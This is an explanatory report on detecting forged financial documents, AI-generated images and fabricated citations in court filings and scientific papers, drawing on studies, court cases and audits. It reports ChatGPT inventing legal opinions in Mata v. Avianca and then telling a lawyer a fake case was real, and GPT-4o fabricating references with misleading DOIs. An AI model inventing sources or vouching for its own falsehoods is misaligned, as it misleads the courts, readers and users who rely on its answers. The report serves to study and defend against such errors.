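|---|---|---|
| Itself | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only another file in the package | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| Nothing | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers usually missed a mismatch even when it was within a single file. A mismatch between files is harder to notice because the reviewer has to remember a number from one document while reading another, in a package of more than 40. For example, nobody reported that the account numbers on the payslips differed from those on the bank statements.

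None of the reviewers' concerns about appearance corresponded to an actual edit. On seven savings statements, they thought that transactions looked cropped or that the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. These seven judgements count among the 14 only because the reviewers also noticed the account numbers. They suspected three other files because of genuine features: a large transfer from a savings certificate, an empty brokerage account, and amounts of less than a dollar on a tax form. Some payslips still had the original owner's name in their bookmarks, but no reviewer mentioned it, perhaps because their PDF viewers didn't display bookmarks.

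The study is too small to show how well loan reviewers in general would do. Each of the three reviewers saw a different package, so differences in skill can't be separated from differences in the documents. Each earned $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, or roughly one and a half to four minutes per file. The researchers did not record how long the reviewers took. One reviewer later reported labelling mistakes and changed 18 verdicts from "suspicious" to "clear", leaving 15 "suspicious" verdicts in the whole study. The first author alone decided whether an edit supported each concern.

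Document type may also explain part of the pattern in the table. Most files without a mismatch were credit-card statements, whereas many of those that did not match another file were tax forms and payroll records. Reviewers may treat these document types differently.

The packages contained no genuine files, so the study couldn't measure a false positive rate. It also doesn't show how many of the loans a lender would have approved. A lender decides on a whole application, and one well-founded concern can stop an applicant whose other documents look fine. Ren and colleagues pooled the three reviewers' results, so it is unclear whether all three invented applicants would have been suspected for good reason.

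The conflict of interest is also a little unclear, because the ethics statement describes the authors as Scam AI employees, while a first-page note says that some are independent researchers. The paper doesn't test the company's products, and it warns against assuming that any particular product would have caught the forgeries.

### Altered fields and newer image models

Scam AI also publishes AIForge-Doc, a collection of documents in which an image model has redrawn selected fields. The first version contains 4,061 forgeries made with Gemini 2.5 and Ideogram v2. The second contains 3,066 made with GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model.

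ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that people correctly identified GPT-Image-2 forgeries 50.1% of the time, about the same as chance. Two forensic programs that look for image tampering, TruFor and DocTamper, scored 0.599 and 0.585, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-Image-2 itself classified nearly 85% of the forgeries as genuine, and more detailed instructions made its answers worse.

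The edits in this test changed fields such as totals, dates and transaction numbers. A changed total normally doesn't match the prices above it, so adding up the prices might have exposed some forgeries that looked perfect. Ren and colleagues describe the study as a comparison between forgeries and their originals. The 50.1% result therefore mainly shows how well people compare pictures, and is a poor guide to how well they would do if they checked the sums.

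Some software can recognise GPT-Image-2's images. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a newer detector that was 95.77% accurate on them. But that result covers the model's images in general, not documents with one altered field, and detectors tend to do worse on documents.

Fu and colleagues, including researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared how well detectors catch AI-redrawn documents and AI-redrawn ordinary photographs. They collected 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, then had the same image models redraw both sets. They adjusted each detector so that it would wrongly flag 5% of the real images. The best detector caught 72.7% of the redrawn ordinary photographs on average, but only 59.4% of the redrawn documents. Detectors did better on areas with dense text than on blank paper, which contains few detectable traces.

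### What independent tests found

No team outside Scam AI appears to have repeated the receipt study or the loan study. The closest independent comparison is *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), from the Université de Montréal. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image models to make 1,200 imitations. They then tested four AI models and 136 people without specialist training.

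The people did worst on receipts, missing 29.1% of the fakes and rejecting 51.3% of the real ones, for an overall accuracy of 60.8%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 90.0% accurate on receipts. None of the models flagged a real image as fake in any category, so Gemini 3 Flash must have caught about 88% of the fake receipts.

This agrees with the finding in Zhang and colleagues' Scam AI study that the best model does better than untrained people on receipts. But people in the Montreal study rejected real receipts about four times as often as those in the Scam AI study. One likely reason is that the Montreal participants knew some images were fake and had to say which, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked only for realism scores. The Montreal participants' explanations show that they often mistook creases and warping, which are normal on thermal paper, for signs of AI.

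The website probably also made sums hard to check, because it showed images at most 450 pixels high with no zoom, and the prices on a long receipt would have been hard to read. Taking longer didn't seem to help. Across all categories, the fastest fifth of answers were 72.0% accurate and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longest on the hardest images.

The models' results depended heavily on which generator made the image. Across all categories, they caught an average of 97.6% of images from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 14.8% from GPT-Image-1.5 and 5.9% from Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gemini 3 Flash's good result on receipts is an average over easy and difficult generators, so its recall may be much lower against the best generators.

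Using several models together would not solve this problem, because they tend to miss the same images. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If their mistakes had been independent, that share would have been only about 10%.

The models' stated confidence was not a useful guide to their accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5 out of 7, but only 29% when it gave 7. People were more accurate when they felt more certain, so their doubts are a better guide than the models' to which documents need a second look.

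In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test using AI-generated images that look credible, twenty university students caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real images. People in the Montreal study did similarly, catching 65.4% of the fakes across all categories and wrongly flagging the same share of real images. Taking the majority vote of five students in *SynCred-Bench* raised the share of fakes caught only slightly, to 63.0%, but reduced the share of real images wrongly flagged to 27.0%.

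### Identity documents

Research on generated identity documents has focused on their appearance. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested image models including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana. The models reproduced a document's layout and colours but failed on the details that specialists examine.

Documents generated from scratch often contained meaningless letters or looked too clean. When Vinogradov asked for Californian driving licences, several models inserted pictures of bears, apparently because the state is associated with them. Editing caused subtler errors. A model that replaced the portrait also smoothed the security pattern around it, made tiny text unreadable and sometimes changed the texture of the whole card. None of the models could convincingly imitate the grain of a laser-engraved or inkjet-printed photograph.

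Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the threat from these models when checks include the document's material and texture. The study describes selected examples and gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how many such documents a bank would catch. A blurred or compressed photo hides most of these faults, and Vinogradov suggests asking for a short video of the document being tilted to see whether its hologram changes as it should.

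These faults are visual, so a consistency check on the document's data would not find them. Vinogradov suspects that underground sites such as OnlyFake make little use of AI and mainly insert personal details into templates copied from real documents. A good template would avoid many of the visual faults.

### Contradictions that reviewers miss

Reviewers in the loan study judged 132 files. Of these, 101 contradicted themselves or another file, but the reviewers raised a concern based on an edit in only 14. The detection rate was therefore low more because people missed contradictions or didn't report them than because there were too few to find.

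AI reviewers sometimes report a contradiction in a document but still accept the document as genuine. In the receipt study, GPT-5 Nano reported an arithmetic fault on 67.7% of the generated receipts but classified only 53.0% of all the generated receipts as fake. It must therefore have accepted at least one in seven of them despite reporting a fault. A person or program that reads only the final verdict would miss those faults.

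Models also have trouble finding contradictions. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that work with both images and text. Most could recognise individual items, but performance fell when they had to combine several clues to find a logical contradiction. Prompting them to reason step by step helped only a little, while methods that combined formal rules with close reading of the image gave steadier improvements. CogniCred, presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2026, tests a related ability with forged credentials that Ren and colleagues describe as requiring reasoning to detect.

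Spotting some contradictions takes common sense. One fake image in the Montreal study showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models classified it as real with high confidence. GPT-5.1's explanation cited the natural-looking textures and lighting.

Comparing identifiers needs much less judgement. A program could extract every account and taxpayer number from a loan package and list the ones that disagree. It would also flag some honest applicants, because people have several accounts and banks hide different digits when they print account numbers. A person would still have to decide whether each mismatch had an innocent explanation, but would no longer have to search more than 40 files for mismatches. Ren and colleagues recommend evaluating such checks alongside human review, but they did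 not measure how many more forgeries the checks would catch or how many genuine applications they would flag.

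## What do court cases show about fabricated citations and evidence?

A court brief gets a more hostile reading than a loan application because the other side can gain by finding a mistake in it. As a result, there are many public records of fabricated citations in briefs. The best-known case is a New York lawsuit from 2023.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyers replied on 1 March with a filing that cited several cases in his favor. Steven Schwartz had researched it with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases.

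Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations and told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. They listed seven that they could not find and said the few real ones did not support Mata's arguments. The court ran its own search and could not find all the cases either. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed eight, some of them only excerpts, and said he could not find the ninth. ChatGPT had invented six of the eight.

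One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Castel's court used issuer confirmation by asking the Eleventh Circuit's clerk about the decision. According to the *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023) of 4 May, the clerk replied that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010, and that the docket number on the opinion belonged to a different case.

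The invented opinions also contradict themselves. *Varghese* begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes Anish Varghese's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy starts under one chapter of US law and continues under another without explanation. A second opinion, *Petersen*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as a precedent. A third refers to a bankruptcy filing by United Airlines in 1992, ten years before the airline's actual one. Castel thought that reading just the opening passages of *Varghese* would have shown it was nonsense.

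Schwartz had run the right check but ignored the result. He searched for *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the reply that it existed and was available in two commercial legal databases. This was not an external check, because the same program had generated the fake case.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty between them and to write to Mata and every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. The lawyers had stood by the cases until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers questioned the citations, and Castel wrote that an early admission would have made the record "look quite different".

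### Why an invented case is easy to catch

A US case citation gives the volume and page where the case is printed. The invented citation for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The contents of a volume never change, so an invented citation usually leads to a different case. This one leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. The checker therefore finds a contradiction instead of just failing to find a match. This is faster than the usual process of proving that something does not exist.

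Looking up a legal citation is also free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that finds the case for a given citation. A version for software developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Nothing comparable exists for payslips or hospital certificates, whose issuers keep their records private.

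The opposing party sees a fabricated citation and has a reason to check it. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage foreclosure appeal in which the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. When the lender's lawyer noticed, the borrower's side called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more fake cases while defending itself, bringing the total in the appeal papers to 23. If neither side checks, the judge may still catch the problem, because judges and their clerks read the cases they intend to rely on.

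Sometimes nobody checks the citations. A Georgia judge ruled for a party whose argument seemingly rested on AI-made citations, and an appeals panel had to vacate the order (Belanger, 2025, *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). A court can also be the source of the error. In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a case with a fabricated citation. Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI in that case.

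### How many cases, and what happened to the filers

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the entries and counted 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

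The October download included 1,492 US cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of its British cases as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% as involving other lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Neither collection shows which group makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

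New cases seem to be getting less frequent. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds older decisions. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the November total leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so more than 200 of the older cases seem to have been added to the database since then.

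Penalties range from a warning to suspension. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and an order to pay money in 158. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. These figures combine penalties with awards of the other side's legal fees. People without lawyers often receive only a warning. Charlotin lists an Ohio litigant who had to pay $100 in May 2026 after citing five invented cases. The same month, a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for six months over four false quotations.

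Appeals courts have repeatedly said that candour can reduce the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have led to a lesser sanction. In June the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also wrote that prompt disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty.

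Some lawyers cite fake cases again even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. He or she promised that it wouldn't happen again and then, as one justice pointed out, cited non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a guest post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes The Guardian's report that a senior crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search.

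Confirming that a citation is fabricated does not establish whether AI produced it. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, 466 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports a Nebraska Supreme Court decision of 4 December 2026 about a brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer could not explain the citations but said nobody had used generative AI to write that section of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. A different tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case from January 2026, a lawyer had taken a non-existent citation from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The judge denied sanctions because the lawyer had not acted recklessly or in bad faith, according to Charlotin.

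### Why the database gives no recall

The database's 2,334 cases are only those in which somebody noticed the problem and a court then wrote about it, so the total can't show whether courts noticed half of all affected filings or a tenth. The database also leaves out fabrications that an opponent spotted and the filer withdrew before any judge commented.

The same gap affects estimates of how common the problem is. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 US cases in the database with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio warns that the true number is almost certainly higher because some bad citations go unnoticed. The 40 million presumably also include many routine cases with no cited precedents, which lowers the rate further. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't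 that many cases, all things considered, which may be right, but the database can't confirm it.

A better method would be to draw a random sample of filings and look up every citation, as researchers have done with scientific papers. Charlotin has built a program called PelAIkan that could do part of this work, and one result suggests that courts miss some fabrications. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas judge warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any fabrications. Charlotin ran the program on the brief and found at least two. An independent test would be more convincing, since Charlotin offers demonstrations of PelAIkan to prospective users. A single brief is also weak evidence about the overall rate.

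### Real cases that don't say what the brief claims

A lookup shows only that a case exists. It is harder to catch a brief that cites a real case but invents a quotation from it, or cites it for a point the court never made. *Mata* involved both problems. Schwartz's *Varghese* opinion attributed a quotation to a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, that does not contain it. Of the real authorities in the original filing, Castel found that only one fully supported the point for which the lawyers cited it, and a second partly did.

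Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains why such citations are hard to catch. The case appears in a legal database, and a quick skim may confirm that it deals with a related area of law. To find the error, the reader has to work out what the court decided and compare that with the claim in the brief. To check a quotation, the reader only has to search the opinion for the exact words, if the full text is available.

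*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) tests citation checking by planting errors in a set of 1,300 excerpts. Most come from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers widely used AI. The researchers gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and asked it to check the citations.

| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
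|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation does not match the opinion | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Overall recall was 82.8%, nearly 20 percentage points higher than when GPT-5 worked without searching. The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page breaks. Liu and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, so it is unclear how many correct citations a court would have to recheck. GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes by human authors in the old briefs, such as volume 216 in place of 276, so a wrong citation may be a typing error.

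The 84% for unsupported claims is impressive, but it comes from errors that researchers planted. A lawyer who stretches a precedent, or a chatbot that blurs two related rules, may produce a subtler mismatch. These mismatches are also harder to settle than whether page 1339 contains *Varghese*, because reasonable lawyers can disagree about what a case stands for.

Courts are seeing more of the errors that are harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Research tools made for lawyers don't eliminate these errors. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in systems that retrieve real legal sources before answering.

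A partial correction can make a false claim harder to find. In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and Vaquill reports that the judge called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar episode in Delaware, where a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal propositions in the brief. After such edits, looking up cases or searching for quoted words would not reveal anything wrong.

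### Invented evidence

Evidence comes from the parties' own lives and isn't listed in a public register, so a judge can't look up a photograph of a dented car the way they can look up a cited case. The opposing party still gains by exposing a fake, but may have no record to compare it with.

Claims about evidence that the court already holds are an exception. When the defence lawyer in the New Mexico murder appeal filed a brief with invented witnesses, anyone could have checked it against the trial transcript. Georgia's appeals court faced a similar problem in *Tolbert v. State* in January 2026 and referred the lawyer to the state bar. Charlotin's database records two false quotations from exhibits or submissions in that case. It lists misquoted and fabricated exhibits under the same heading, "Exhibits or Submissions", so it is a poor guide to how often people forge evidence.

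The clearest example of an AI-made exhibit is a video in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute from 2025. The plaintiffs submitted it as testimony from a real witness. The judge became suspicious because the witness spoke in a monotone and repeated the same facial expressions every few seconds. Tan and colleagues mention the case as one of the earliest of its kind and note that the court rejected the video and imposed sanctions. A better generator could have avoided the flaws the judge noticed. A contradiction between the testimony and other evidence would not have depended on the video's quality, but such evidence can be hard to get. In the Hobart case, police had to obtain the hospital's files, whereas Avianca's lawyers could search for *Varghese* from their desks.

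### How well people and AI judge photographic evidence

In their Montreal study of photographs from everyday disputes, Tan and colleagues tested how well people could tell real images from AI-generated fakes using only the picture. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each real photograph, and image models generated the fakes from those descriptions. Each fake therefore showed much the same scene as a real photograph, which made the two harder to tell apart by subject. Each participant judged ten real images and ten fakes.

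People's results, like the AI models', depended heavily on which generator made the image. They caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini 3 Pro Image, which is no better than guessing. Practice during the session didn't help, since accuracy was about the same on the last five images as on the first five.

Three programs built specifically to detect AI images did far worse than people. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes, another caught 1.2% and the best caught 9.2%. They rarely flagged real photographs, but a court that relied on them would have accepted nearly every fake in the test.

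People and general-purpose AI models tended to make different mistakes, which suggests using both. People were right when most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of images, and the reverse happened on 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on another 15.2%, and Tan and colleagues conclude that no method based on looking at the picture would work for those images.

These numbers don't show how often a court would be fooled, because the participants had none of the material that surrounds an exhibit in a real case, such as testimony, other documents and a record of who had handled the file. A consistency check needs that material. For example, a lawyer could compare a photograph of a damaged car with the repair bill, the insurer's earlier photographs and the weather on the day of the accident.

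Tan and colleagues warn that excessive doubt, which led their participants to reject many real photographs, could also discredit honest evidence. Castel similarly worried in *Mata* that once people know fake opinions exist, a litigant could defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

### Court rules on citations and evidence

US courts mostly punish fabricated citations under rules that predate generative AI. Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The duty also covers self-represented litigants, and it doesn't depend on who or what made the error. The Nebraska Supreme Court took the same view of lawyers' duties in its December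 decision, so it could refer the lawyer for discipline without deciding whether AI was involved.

Some courts have added explicit requirements. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". That wording would also cover a false quotation from a real authority. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a certification rule on AI for all its cases. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task.

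A certificate makes it easier to punish a lawyer but doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the citations. LoDuca had already sworn to the filing in *Mata*. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen citations automatically before or when a brief is filed, and give the public free access to all opinions so that people without a lawyer can check their own citations. Screening would cover every brief, whether or not an opponent looks up the cases. It would work better on invented cases than on real ones that are misused.

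The standard for admitting evidence is lower. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers an exhibit needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a photograph, testimony from a witness who says they took it is usually enough.

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a computer analysis of how an accident happened. It covers evidence that a party acknowledges is machine-generated, so it would do little about a fake passed off as an ordinary photograph.

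The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence also drafted Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes, but kept it in reserve instead of publishing it with Rule 707. Under that draft, a party who challenges an exhibit must first produce enough evidence to support a reasonable finding that AI fabricated it. The side offering the exhibit must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. A failed consistency check, such as a photograph showing car damage that the repair bill doesn't mention, could support the challenge, but it would not by itself show that AI was involved.

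## How well does looking up references work across the scientific literature?

With scientific papers, unlike court records, researchers can collect millions of documents and look up every reference, including those nobody has questioned. Their audits have found thousands of fabricated citations that editors and reviewers missed. But most of the references flagged by lookup software turn out to be real, so a failed lookup is weak evidence of fabrication until a person has checked it.

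### How a lookup works

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked references in 17,842 papers from six recent conferences on language technology. One reference lists a 2024 paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts" by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, supposedly presented at ACL, a leading conference in the field. Checking a reference like this takes five steps.

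First, a program extracts the references from the paper. This often goes wrong because reference lists in PDFs run across columns and pages. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a common extraction program, sometimes recovered only about ten citations from a paper with 50, so they used a second program to locate the reference list first.

Second, the program splits the reference into authors, title, year, venue and any identifier. The best-known identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that links to a publication's web page.

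Third, the program searches several databases, because none covers everything. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CiteVerifier that tries an index of computer science papers, then Google Scholar, then the open web. If all three fail, a language model rereads the original reference in case the program split it wrongly, and the search starts again.

Fourth, the program compares the cited title with the closest one it found. Both teams used a measure of this kind:

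similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

Both teams set the similarity cut-off for a match at 0.9, which allows for typing errors and misread letters but also lets some false matches through. Suppose two titles differ only in that one ends in "older women" and the other in "older men", and the longer title has 65 characters. Deleting two letters turns the first into the second, so their similarity is 1 − 2/65, or 0.97, although they describe different studies.

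Finally, a person checks whatever the program couldn't match. Sakai and colleagues found no such paper by Chen, Kumar and Yang at ACL 2024, and no paper with a similar title anywhere.

The last step, having people check the flagged references, takes the most work. CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references in papers on AI and computer security, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed 739 as invalid. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, the software flagged at least one reference in each of 2,950 papers, but only 295 of those papers contained a fabricated citation. Several flags in one paper were much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single flag. Fabricated citations appeared in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more.

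### Misread references and mixed-up ones

Errors in extracting citations can invalidate an audit. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) revised the figure to 0.14%.

The program used in the first audit extracted references from PDFs. Where the PDF text had lost its spaces, the program treated the words after a DOI as part of the DOI, and the lookup failed. It also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter took the reference lists from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated citations among 9,012 references. None of the 13 was among the 939 references labelled phantoms in the first audit, and nine were in papers from which the program had extracted no references.

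Nine of the 13 references mixed real and invented details. One cites ContrastiveMix, a real system described at a 2024 conference, but gives the wrong authors and an altered title. Because titles like this resemble real ones, the software classed eight of the 13 as partial matches instead of missing. Adding an automatic comparison of authors exposed only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

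In *Testing Our Foundations*, written for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues found similar mixtures in computing education research. They examined 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated. Of these, 17 combined a real paper's title with at least one author who had not written it. A lookup that compares only titles would pass all 17.

Comparing authors as well creates more false alarms. Denny and colleagues reviewed 828 references whose authors seemed wrong. In 229 of them, the paper had printed the reference correctly, but the publisher's database had garbled it. The database had turned the author name Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

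### Why a working DOI is not enough

Clicking the DOI is a quick way to check a reference, but it can mislead, as Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write six short literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. They then searched for all 176 citations by hand, and for the hardest cases they looked through the journal issue where the article should have appeared.

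GPT-4o had invented 35 of the 176 references. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the fakes, of which 21 (64%) led to real but unrelated articles and 12 did not work. Anyone who checked only that the link opened a journal's page would have accepted those 21.

A wrong DOI doesn't prove that a reference is fake either. Among the citations to real works, 38% of the DOIs were wrong.

The checker therefore has to compare both the title and the authors registered under the DOI with those in the reference. Comparing only the titles can miss a fake. Two of the fakes that İlter found carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. One gave the number of a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but added "with GPT-4" to the title and invented a list of authors.

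The share of fake citations also depends on the subject. Of GPT-4o's citations on depression, which has an enormous literature, 6% were fake, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Fakes were most common on the less familiar topics, where a reviewer is less likely to know the literature well enough to notice them.

### Two audits of millions of papers

Two teams published much larger audits in 2026. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review).

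Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall rate of fabricated references without trying to decide which individual ones were fake. Any lookup leaves some real references unmatched, so they measured how often this happened before language models were in wide use and treated any later increase as fabrication. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

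The rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Assuming these trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025.

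Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit as a letter in The Lancet. It covers PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team checked the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a DOI or a PubMed number. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier did not match the cited details and its title did not appear in major databases. It used a language model to help remove false alarms, then validated results by hand.

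The team found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated citations in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz's team found there in three years. Different definitions explain at least part of the gap. Topaz's team left out more than 28 million references without an identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. The team's total is therefore a minimum, but it consists of specific references that a journal can investigate.

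The estimate by Zhao and colleagues includes fakes without identifiers, but it could also include real references that became harder to match after 2022, for instance because authors cited more sources that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues call it a likely lower bound, but this holds only if ordinary matching errors stayed about as common as before.

Neither audit can show that AI invented a particular reference. Zhao and colleagues have the better evidence that AI drove the overall increase, because fabricated citations were more common in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use. Topaz's team found a sharp rise at about the same time, but Badalova and Mayr note that in its letter the team also considers deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake research papers, as possible explanations. Xu and colleagues point out that references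 to non-existent works also appeared before generative AI.

Fake references are spread across many papers. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references had no match. At the extreme, Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* describes one paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake.

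### What editors and reviewers missed

ArXiv's moderators screen papers before posting them, but they don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. This suggests the moderators were rejecting many of the worst papers, perhaps for other faults. But 78.8% of the fabricated references were in papers that the moderators accepted, because they accept far more papers than they reject.

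Peer review removed few fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the non-existent citations were still there. Journals in the top tenth for impact had noticeably fewer fabricated citations and those in the bottom tenth had more, with no clear trend in between.

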